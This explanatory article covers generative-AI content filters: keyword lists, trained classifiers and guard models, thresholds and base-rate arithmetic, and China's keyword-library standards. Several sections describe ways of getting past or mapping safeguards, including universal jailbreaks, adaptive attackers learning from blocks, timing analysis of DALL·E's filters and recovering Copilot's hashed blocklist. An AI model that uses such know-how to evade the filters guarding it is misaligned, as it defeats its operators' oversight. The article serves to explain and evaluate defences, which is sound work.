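# Content filters for generative AI: keyword lists, trained classifiers and the contest with adversarial prompts

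## What a content filter does and how its errors are counted

A content filter for generative AI is software that checks both the requests people send to a text or image generator and the output it produces, and blocks material that the operator's rules forbid. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all run such filters on their services. The forbidden material ranges from sexual images of real people to malware and methods for making biological weapons. A keyword layer compares the text with a list of words, phrases or patterns. Semantic classifiers, which are trained models, score text or images by meaning rather than exact wording.

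People who want blocked material reword their requests, operators update the filters, and people reword their requests again, much as happened with spam. The share of harmful material a filter catches is not enough to judge how well an operator is doing, because a filter can catch nearly all of it and still be wrong almost every time it blocks something.

### The path of a request

Before a chatbot's model receives a user's question, the service adds the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, any attached files and sometimes search results. The first check covers the combined text, so content the user never typed can cause a block, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of its most capable generally available models.

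Services respond in different ways when this input check finds a problem. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, returns an error instead of an answer, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Anthropic's apps often send a flagged biology or hacking request to a less capable model and label the answer with that model's name. The company can also let the request through but add instructions that steer the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this method for suspected spam and malware.

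A request that passes goes to the model, and the output checks begin as the model writes. Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece, so the operator has to choose between speed and caution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes an output classifier that updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the reply off when the score gets too high, by which time the user has seen the beginning. In one of the paper's trials, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired.

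For some users of its programming interface, OpenAI holds back the whole reply until extra checks finish, and shows no text if the checks fail. Users of ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, can experience a similar delay on cybersecurity and biology questions. The accompanying notice does not mean that the company has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

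An image service can check the finished picture before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at several stages. A language model compares the request with the company's policy before the request reaches the image generator. A second model, which handles both text and pictures, then checks everything that goes into the generator and the image that comes out. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look through conversations later for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts as a result.

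A filter can also fail to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only sign is an error message in the data returned with the reply. A classifier's accuracy figures don't include these exchanges, because it never scored them.

### Filters and trained refusals

Developers also train the models themselves to turn down harmful requests. That training changes how the model behaves. A filter is a separate component, and the operator can tighten it, retrain it or switch it off without touching the model. (A linear probe, a small classifier that works from the guarded model's internal activations, sits closer to the model than other filters do, but it too is a separate component with its own score.)

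A classifier block and the model's own refusal are hard to tell apart from outside. Both reach a developer's program with the same label, "refusal", according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Only an additional field identifies the classifier that fired, and it can be empty.

The difference matters when reading test results, because a refusal counts as a success whether the model or the filter produced it. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by running the same jailbreak attempts with and without their classifiers. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%.

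Adding trained refusals to a filter reduces forbidden output but also increases wrongful refusals. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results for an earlier image generator on a test set built from thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding forbidden output and 0.941 for not refusing permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse too, the scores were 0.971 and 0.856. Forbidden output therefore fell by about a third, while wrongful refusals rose from roughly 6% to over 14% of permitted requests.

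### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier produces a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the filter acts. The meaning of the score differs between services. Google scores the probability that content is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* guide for developers explains that "The robot punched me" may therefore score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader might find the second sentence worse. Microsoft scores severity instead and by default blocks anything of medium severity or above, in both requests and replies. The default method on Google's cloud platform uses both probability and severity scores, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

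Whatever the score means, the filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless content that it flags. A false negative is harmful content that it misses. Several rates follow from these, and people often confuse them:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful content that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.
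- The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which the filter acts, rightly or wrongly.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is really harmful. It describes the users and not the filter.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content, and raising it does the reverse. With a given classifier, the operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

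Some operators deliberately accept many false positives in order to miss less harmful content. Bricken and colleagues write that Anthropic tuned the Fable 5 filters "first for robustness", so benign technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic defends this choice in biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. The probably harmless content that an operator blocks on purpose makes up a safety margin. By any ordinary standard, blocking a toxicologist's question is a false positive, even if the filter's written rules require it. Two people can therefore correctly report quite different false positive rates for the same filter on the same traffic, depending on whether they count such blocks as errors.

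### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful exchanges are rare, even a filter with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Consider a hypothetical service that handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges, or 95, and 0.05% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged exchanges are harmful, which gives the filter a precision of 1.9%.

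With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here *b* is one in 100,000, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Moving the threshold changes the result less than one might hope. The middle row of the table is the case just described, and the other two rows assume a lower and a higher threshold on the same classifier.

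| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | about 50,000 (0.5%) | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95 | about 5,000 (0.05%) | 1.9% |
| High | 80 | about 500 (0.005%) | 14% |

Even at the high threshold, which misses four times as many harmful exchanges as the middle one, six in seven alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 95%, the filter could flag only 95 harmless exchanges out of nearly 10 million. If the base rate were a hundred times higher, with 10,000 harmful exchanges, about two in three of the same filter's alarms at the middle threshold would be real.

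Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. It assumed a site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. If a detector caught every intrusive entry and raised a false alarm on one harmless entry in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of the intrusive entries, 58% would be real. But with a false alarm on one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusive entry. When intrusions are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

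Axelsson worried that the person on duty would learn to ignore the alarms. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants. The worry applies only partly to AI filters, because automatic blocking doesn't depend on a person's attention. In the invented service, a harmless exchange has a one in 2,000 chance of being wrongly blocked, which many service operators would accept. False alarms are a bigger problem when they lead to something worse than a lost answer. If staff read every flagged exchange, 98% of what they read would be innocent people's conversations. If a single flag closed an account, nearly everyone shut out would have done nothing wrong.

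This is also a reason to check what a published percentage is a percentage of. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer Anthropic filter run on a month of real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. These are different quantities, but they nearly coincide as long as harmful traffic is far rarer than flags. In the invented service, for example, the flag rate is 0.051% and the false positive rate is 0.050%. Anyone with the logs can compute a flag rate without judging any conversations, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the filter misses. A flagged conversation also isn't always refused. In the same system, a first stage that uses little compute picked out about 5.5% of traffic, and a second, more compute-intensive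 check determined what to block.

Results from adversarial tests need the same care. OpenAI tested its Images 2.5 safeguards with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. For the larger of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with a forbidden image being shown. The 1.09% is a share of all prompts, most of which never produced anything to catch. Among the prompts that ended in either a block or a forbidden image, the safeguards missed nearly 5%. Because every prompt in the set was an attempt to break the rules, neither figure gives the share of forbidden images in ordinary use, as OpenAI cautions.

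### Jailbreaks and adaptive attackers

All of these rates treat harmful requests as a fixed set, but some of those requests come from people trying to get past the filter. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should stop. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, or get only an answer too vague to be useful.

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon has to get through many steps, needs exact instructions for each, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only now and then is of little help to such a person, while someone with a universal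 jailbreak in effect has a model with no safeguards. The threshold for "universal" is a convention, though. Cunningham and colleagues, summarising the same definition, write of "a majority" of the target queries, which is easier to achieve.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the filter responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on such attacks, takes its title from the fact that the defender has to commit to a filter first. Each block then gives the attacker some information, and messages that help an honest user understand a refusal can also help the attacker. Defenders can respond by making probing expensive. Anthropic charges developers for some requests that its filters refuse before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale circumvention attempts.

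A 95% detection rate describes only past attacks, and an adaptive attacker changes methods, so the kinds of evidence about filters differ in what they can show. The history of spam filtering and network intrusion detection covers decades of the same contest, long enough to see whether either side ever won, though with other technology. Theory can establish that no filter of a certain type will catch everything, given assumptions that a real service may or may not meet. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled examples, allow a fair comparison between filters, but the examples don't change in response to the filter, and the designers choose what share of them is harmful. Red-teaming, in which operators authorise people, often paid, to attack a filter, gives the best idea of how many hours a determined person needs to break it. Live services provide real traffic and real base rates. They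 show wrongful blocks fairly well, because users complain, but misses badly, because nobody labels the exchanges that the filter let through. Incidents reveal a few of those misses, and a single one is enough to prove that a failure can happen, though not how often it does.

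## Keyword lists: how they match and what known lists contain

A keyword layer checks text in several steps, and the operator's choices at each one affect what the filter blocks.

### From raw text to a match

Computers store letters as numeric codes, and two words that look identical on screen can have different codes. A filter therefore starts by normalising the text, which means converting variants to one standard form. It turns capitals into lower case, removes invisible characters and reduces repeated spaces to one. Unicode, the international standard that assigns codes to characters, includes procedures for converting variants such as the extra-wide Latin letters of East Asian typesetting. They do not convert a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", because the two are different letters, so the filter needs a separate table of look-alikes.

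Too much normalising causes errors of its own. A filter that deletes every space turns "shop ornaments" into "shopornaments", which contains "porn".

Searching a text for 10,000 terms one at a time would be wasteful. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick of Bell Laboratories published a method that finds all the terms in a single pass. The program merges the list into a tree in which each path from the root spells a term, and terms that begin alike share the start of their path. Each point in the tree also has a fallback link. When the next letter doesn't fit, the program follows the link to the longest ending of the letters matched so far that also begins a term on the list.

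Suppose the list contains only "harm" and "arms", and the text is "charms".

| Letter read | Position in the tree | Term found |
|---|---|---|
| c | root | |
| h | h | |
| a | ha | |
| r | har | |
| m | harm | harm |
| s | arms, after falling back from "harm" to "arm" | arms |

At the last letter, no term continues from "harm" with an "s", so the program follows the link from "harm" to "arm", the start of "arms", and continues from there without rereading the text. For a text of *n* letters containing *z* matches, the search takes time proportional to *n* + *z*, however many terms are on the list. Building the tree takes longer with a longer list, but the program only does it when the list changes.

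To avoid blocking a harmless word like "charms", the filter can check word boundaries and accept a match only if there is no letter directly before or after it. Both matches in "charms" fail that test, but so do the matches in "harmed" and "harmful", so the operator has to list those words separately or write a pattern. A pattern, which programmers call a regular expression, describes a set of strings. For example, `harm(s|ed|ful)?` covers four words, and another pattern could cover every number laid out like a payment card's. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the boundary test works there only if other software has first divided the text into words.

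The remaining exceptions go on an allow-list, and the filter ignores any match inside a listed name or phrase. For any other match, the operator chooses a response, such as refusing the request, masking the word, cutting off the reply, warning the user or sending the text to a slower check.

### What lists do well, and their two built-in errors

A keyword layer needs far less computing power than a trained model, so running it on everything is practical. It also always gives the same result for the same text, and the operator can tell which entry caused a block. Some services show the user the entry as well. When a reporter asked the image generator Midjourney for a picture of abortion pills, the reply began "The word 'abortion' is banned", according to The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023).

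Lists are also quick to change, since an operator can add a word and enforce the ban the same day without collecting training data or retraining a model. Midjourney blocked the word "arrest" after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*.

The same example shows the first built-in error, which is that innocent text can contain a listed word. Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 a profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from opening accounts. A word-boundary test would have prevented that, but it can't help with "arrest", which is a complete word that people use for many things besides faking news photographs.

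The second, opposite error is to allow a harmful request because it contains no listed word. The harm usually lies in what a whole sentence asks for. A request for help frightening a former partner, for example, can consist entirely of common words, and adding those words to the list would block nearly everyone. Semantic classifiers are meant to address this problem.

Even one badly chosen entry can block many harmless exchanges. In the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges, a listed word that occurs innocently in one exchange in 1,000 would cause about 10,000 wrongful blocks, twice as many as the whole classifier produced at its middle threshold.

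### Lists that outsiders have seen

Operators rarely publish their lists. Most of what is known comes from researchers who recovered one or from users who ran into the entries.

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, came with a list of 1,170 words, which Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University (NYU) examined in 2021. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes that are easy to calculate from a word but hard to reverse. This hid the list from casual readers, but a patient one could still recover words by calculating the hashes of likely words and looking for matches. Copilot looked for the listed words in both what programmers typed and what it was about to suggest. Alongside offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries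 were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users.

Programmers need some of these sensitive words for ordinary work. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users complained that the assistant stopped when their code dealt with gender. One worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic data categories. The complaints don't prove that "gender" was on the list, though at least one commenter blamed "banned words".

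Midjourney's list was broader in some areas. In February 2023 the service was refusing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "uterine", "cervix" and other terms for the reproductive system, and it sometimes temporarily locked out people who used them. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) described the ban as a temporary measure to stop users from making pornographic or gory pictures. The Intercept found that "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" were allowed but "speculum" was not. One blocked user was a data analyst who wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that companies restrict prompts because it is cheaper and quicker than fixing the model or its training data, and that the result is "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

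The list also varied by country, as The Decoder reported in spring 2023. A much longer version circulated later that year. *Here is a full list of Midjourney banned words* (Demirkol, 2023) sorted it into groups such as gore, drugs, clothing and body parts. It includes "blood", "surgery", "jail", "hot", "clear" and "Xi Jinping". This version is weak evidence of what Midjourney blocked, because the article gives no source for it, some entries appear twice, and others carry stray comments, such as a note that one banned word occurs in "Moby-Dick".

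By then Midjourney had announced a replacement, an "AI moderator" meant to judge words in context, which it introduced with version 5.1 of its image model in May 2023. If the moderator's quick first scan blocked a prompt, the user could appeal to a more powerful system. That second review was expensive, so users were limited to 25 unsuccessful appeals a day. A moderator that considers context can still enforce a blanket ban. Nover reported in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Midjourney began blocking images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The refusals came from the AI moderator.

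In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the session when the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list. The names caused no errors for developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which suggests that the cause was a separate check in the ChatGPT product, not something the model had learned.

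Why these names were on the list is less certain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted briber, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. The dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that the name filter may date from then. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he had not sued. Mark Walters had sued, yet his name caused no error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed the circulating explanations as speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter disputed this in the comments.

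OpenAI explained only the Mayer case. It said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days. The other names still stopped the chatbot after that, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

A name filter of this kind can't distinguish between people with the same name. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class would have been unable to get help sorting the register. The filter also lets outsiders interfere with other people's sessions. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a listed name to a page to make ChatGPT fail when reading it.

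Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock let business customers add their own terms to the built-in filters, and both supply a ready-made profanity list. A company might add terms to keep a chatbot from mentioning a competitor or an unannounced product. The narrowness of a list is an advantage here, because the company knows exactly which string it wants to block.

### What response times revealed about DALL·E

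Response times can reveal a keyword list even when the service never names the banned word, because checking a list is much faster than anything else in the system. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used this difference in *Exposing the Guardrails* to work out how OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 filtered requests.

The researchers collected 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 always refused, including the names of political leaders. They paired each with a slightly altered spelling, sent both versions several times and compared the median response times. DALL·E 2 refused every original within a quarter of a second. It also refused the altered versions, but always later and after more variable delays. A blocklist probably caught the originals, while the altered words passed the list and a slower second filter stopped them. The researchers couldn't identify the second filter, but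 thought it might compare a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning with representations of forbidden subjects.

DALL·E 3's fastest refusal in 4,001 requests took 1.07 seconds, against 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. OpenAI had added a language model that rewrites each prompt in more detail before it reaches the image generator, and the delay suggests that this rewriting happens before any filter acts. An unusually slow first filter could also explain the delay. But identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which is easier to explain with a language model, whose output varies between runs, than with a fixed list.

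Most refusals came within five seconds. A second, smaller group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after successful pictures most often arrived, so a further filter probably examined the finished image. Data that ChatGPT sent to the user's browser showed when the rewriting ended and the drawing began. A cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages correctly in all but five of 362 trials. Errors labelled as content policy violations usually came before the cutoff. Another type, which the researchers attribute to the image check, always came after it.

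They therefore inferred that DALL·E 3's architecture has three parts: a language model that can refuse or rewrite a prompt, a text filter, and a check on the picture. The rewriting also acts as a filter. Among 33 English test prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the rewritten version scored a median of 84% lower for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool. A count of blocked requests would miss the harmful material removed this way.

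OpenAI didn't simply put DALL·E 2's filters in front of DALL·E 3. Of 84 adversarial prompts, DALL·E 2 refused eight that DALL·E 3 accepted and accepted 11 that DALL·E 3 refused. When the researchers tested DALL·E 2 on 100 of the most problematic prompts that DALL·E 3 had rewritten and used, DALL·E 2 refused 23.

All of this is inferred from outside the systems. The evidence for a list in DALL·E 2 is strong, since the two sets of response times didn't overlap. The evidence against one in DALL·E 3 is weaker. A list applied as the first step would probably have produced some refusals in under a second, but one applied after the rewriting wouldn't be obvious from the timings.

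### China's keyword-library rules

While Midjourney was moving away from word lists, Chinese standards bodies were writing them into the rules for generative AI. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least once a week.

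The library has to cover 17 risks in two groups:

- Eight risks come under violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Each should have at least 200 keywords.
- Nine risks concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation. Each should have at least 100.

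These minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so a provider can choose how to allocate the other three-quarters of the smallest acceptable library. The document lists 14 further risks, including copyright infringement, defamation and unreliable medical information, but sets no keyword minimum for them. Classification models have to cover all 31 risks. This division makes sense because a keyword list can match a slur but may miss a defamatory sentence made up entirely of ordinary words.

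Providers use the keywords to screen training data as well as users' requests. Under the 2024 document, a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row, or five times in one day, should face measures such as suspension. A false positive can therefore count towards a suspension.

Another provision discourages overly broad lists. Providers must test their models on questions they should answer, including questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A keyword filter that blocked every mention of a sensitive subject would fail this test if it were active during testing.

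A national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It keeps the same figures for size, coverage and updates but places them in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires providers to check users' input with "keywords, classification models, and other means". The standard drops the fixed limits of three and five violations and lets providers set and announce their own. A new rule requires models that run on a phone or other device to check what they generate with keyword libraries or similar technology, and to update the libraries regularly when the device is online.

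The 10,000-word minimum is formally optional. In the 2024 document, the figures appear in "should" clauses, which TC260 excludes from the overall result of a provider's safety assessment. The 2025 standard as a whole is recommended, not mandatory, as Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, noted in May 2026. *GB/T 45654-2025*, an entry in the catalogue of a company that sells translated standards, listed the standard as "Valid" in March 2026. Regulators can still use it when they register and evaluate services, so providers have a practical reason to meet the figures.

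## Trained classifiers: data, models and thresholds

A semantic classifier learns from examples, unlike a keyword library. Developers gather text or images labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so the examples largely determine what the filter blocks.

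### Three ways to turn text into a score

The cheapest design puts a small classifier on top of an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "How can I scare my ex?" and "ways to make a former girlfriend afraid of me" share almost no words, but their embeddings should lie close together. The small classifier multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *c*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

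$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

Training sets only the weights *w* and the constant, while the encoder stays as it was. This takes little computing power, and one embedding can feed a separate classifier for each kind of harm. The drawback is that the classifier can't recover anything the encoder left out. If two requests differ only in a detail that barely changes the embedding, they get almost the same score. (Linear probes use the same arithmetic.)

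The design also works for images and video. Hive, a content moderation company, computes an embedding of each file it checks for child sexual abuse, deletes the original and classifies the embedding. It does this because it doesn't want to store illegal files, according to its *CSAM Detection* documentation.

OpenAI's free moderation model for developers returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, so developers who dislike OpenAI's thresholds can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the version from September 2024. Some of its category definitions differ only slightly. For example, abuse aimed at an ethnic group counts as hate, but abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment. An earlier version, which OpenAI described in 2022, had a small output layer for each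 category on top of a compact language model. OpenAI trained that language model further for the task instead of leaving it frozen, so the system fell between the embedding design and a guard model.

A guard model is a language model that reads a list of risk categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe", usually with the category that applies. Language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach among openly available models in 2023, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a newer guard model from Astroware AI. Astroware compared its model with Llama Guard 4 in July 2026.

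Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Operators can choose a strict threshold that blocks controversial material or a relaxed one that allows it, without setting a numerical cutoff. One variant writes its verdict as text, and a streaming variant checks a reply token by token as the chatbot produces it.

Guard models learn their categories from labelled examples, so a substantial policy change generally requires new examples and more training. The third design avoids this by giving a general model the written policy and the content to judge at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download, works this way. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and the operator can change the rules by editing the written policy.

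Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the model is based on Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained it on policy-labelling tasks, rewarded consistent judgments, and taught it to explain them. This flexibility requires more computing power and makes each decision slower.

A comparison by Sharma and colleagues suggests that specialised training can be worth the effort. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, three versions of instructions for spotting chemical-weapons content, one of them with 32 worked examples. Classifiers that they had fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals on ordinary traffic and used less computing power than Sonnet did with any of the three. The result may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, because Sonnet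 was a general chatbot without its special training in applying policies.

### From written rules to a working classifier

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, and nobody has a large, varied collection of them to train on. Sharma and colleagues therefore had language models write the examples. They started with a classifier constitution, a set of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless content. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful categories include acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

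A "helpful-only" language model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, then wrote requests covering all the categories, with both harmful and harmless replies to each. Another model removed any remaining refusals, because a refusal labelled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

Examples from a single model tend to sound alike, so the team translated and paraphrased them, changed the standing instructions around them and rewrote them with known jailbreaking techniques, often combining several of these methods. The meaning stayed the same, so each example kept its label. The team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it generate new ones, including long prompts and attacks spread over several turns. The harmless examples also included ordinary requests and replies from outside contractors, not from Anthropic's users.

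The team trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier is a guard model that reads the whole request. It learned to block harmful requests, and also attempts to get an encoded reply, because the output classifier reads only the reply and could not interpret an encoded one.

The output classifier has a harder job, since it must judge a reply before the reply is complete. It is a language model with an extra output that gives a score *s* after every token. During training, the score after each token has to predict whether the *whole* reply will turn out harmful. With *y* = 1 for a harmful reply, *y* = 0 for a harmless one, and *p* for the prediction after *k* of *T* tokens, training minimises

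$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} - \sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_k + (1-y)\log(1-p_k)\,\big]$$

The sum grows whenever a prediction moves away from the correct label. The first term rewards the model for still predicting the next word well, which keeps it from fitting the labels too narrowly, and λ sets the weight of this term.

One complication is that a service can't take back a decision to cut off a reply. If the score for a harmless reply jumps to 0.9 for one token and then falls to 0.1, the user has already lost the answer. The prediction therefore mixes the current score with the highest score so far:

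$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j$$

When ω is 1, a single jump in the score counts against the classifier at every later token, just as it would for the user. But only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal, which can make training unstable. The team started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily until it reached 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

Finally, the team chose a threshold for each classifier by testing many pairs and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on wrongful blocks. Two limits used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the model's own false positive rate, and on single questions the rate could not exceed 5%. The third limit used OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound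 harmful, where the classifiers could add at most five percentage points.

The team then measured refusals on 5,000 conversations that it had not used to pick the thresholds, all from Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai. Reusing the same conversations would have made the filter look better than it was. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so few that chance alone could shift the figure by a tenth or two of a point. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

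Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that larger ones withstood attacks better. More training data also helped, as did more kinds of rewording in general.

### Why harmless near-misses matter

If all of a classifier's harmful training examples are about poisons and all its harmless ones are about recipes and holidays, the simplest rule that fits the labels is that any mention of a poison is harmful. A classifier that learned this rule would in effect be a keyword list that takes far more computation to run. It would score perfectly on similar test examples but block questions from toxicologists, crime novelists and worried parents.

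The remedy is to add harmless training examples that resemble the harmful ones, so that the classifier can't rely on vocabulary alone. OpenAI did this for hate speech by taking template sentences that call a subject selfish or foolish and filling in either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". Only the sentences about people are hateful, although the rest of the wording is identical. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 such synthetic examples to the training data for an earlier version of its moderation model raised its precision on hateful content, averaged over all detection rates, from 0.417 to 0.551. A perfect classifier would score 1. The bias against certain groups also shrank but did not disappear.

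Astroware applied the idea to a whole policy. HaloGuard's constitution has 2,940 subcategories, while earlier open guard models had roughly 9 to 14 categories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless twins that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the purpose, such as to teaching, journalism, medicine or defensive security. The twin of a request for malware might be an administrator's question about how to recognise the same malware on an office network.

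Near-misses reduce wrongful blocks close to the boundary, but a classifier can also wrongly block everyday requests that have nothing to do with any risk. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a separate set of harmless data for these. If developers translate only the harmful examples, perhaps because attackers sometimes switch languages, the classifier may also learn to treat Tamil or Polish itself as a sign of danger. Astroware therefore translated both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages.

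Synthetic twins are written by a model, so they are tidier than what people type. A classifier can do well on them and still misclassify prompts with typing errors, slang or half-finished sentences. To address this, Astroware imitated the style of real collections of prompts.

The refusal rates in Sharma and colleagues are consistent with harmless data being useful, but they don't show how much it helped. An early prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while an improved version refused about 1.74%. Between the two versions, the team greatly expanded the harmless side of the constitution, but it also reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewording. The prototype's thresholds favoured catching attacks over sparing harmless users, so some of the drop must come from changing them.

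### Comparing images with stored concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developers released in 2022, came with a checker simple enough to describe in full. It relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that places pictures and text in the same embedding space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The checker stores the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. After the generator finishes a picture, the checker computes the picture's embedding *x* and measures how closely it points in the same direction as each stored concept *c*:

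$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert c_i \rVert}$$

Each concept has its own cut-off *t*, and the user gets a black square if, for any concept,

$$\cos(x, c_i) - t_i + a > 0$$

The number *a* controls strictness. It is normally zero, and according to a comment in the code, raising it will block more harmless pictures. The checker also has a second list of "special care" concepts. A match there doesn't block the picture, but it raises *a* to 0.01, which makes the cut-offs on the main list slightly stricter for that picture.

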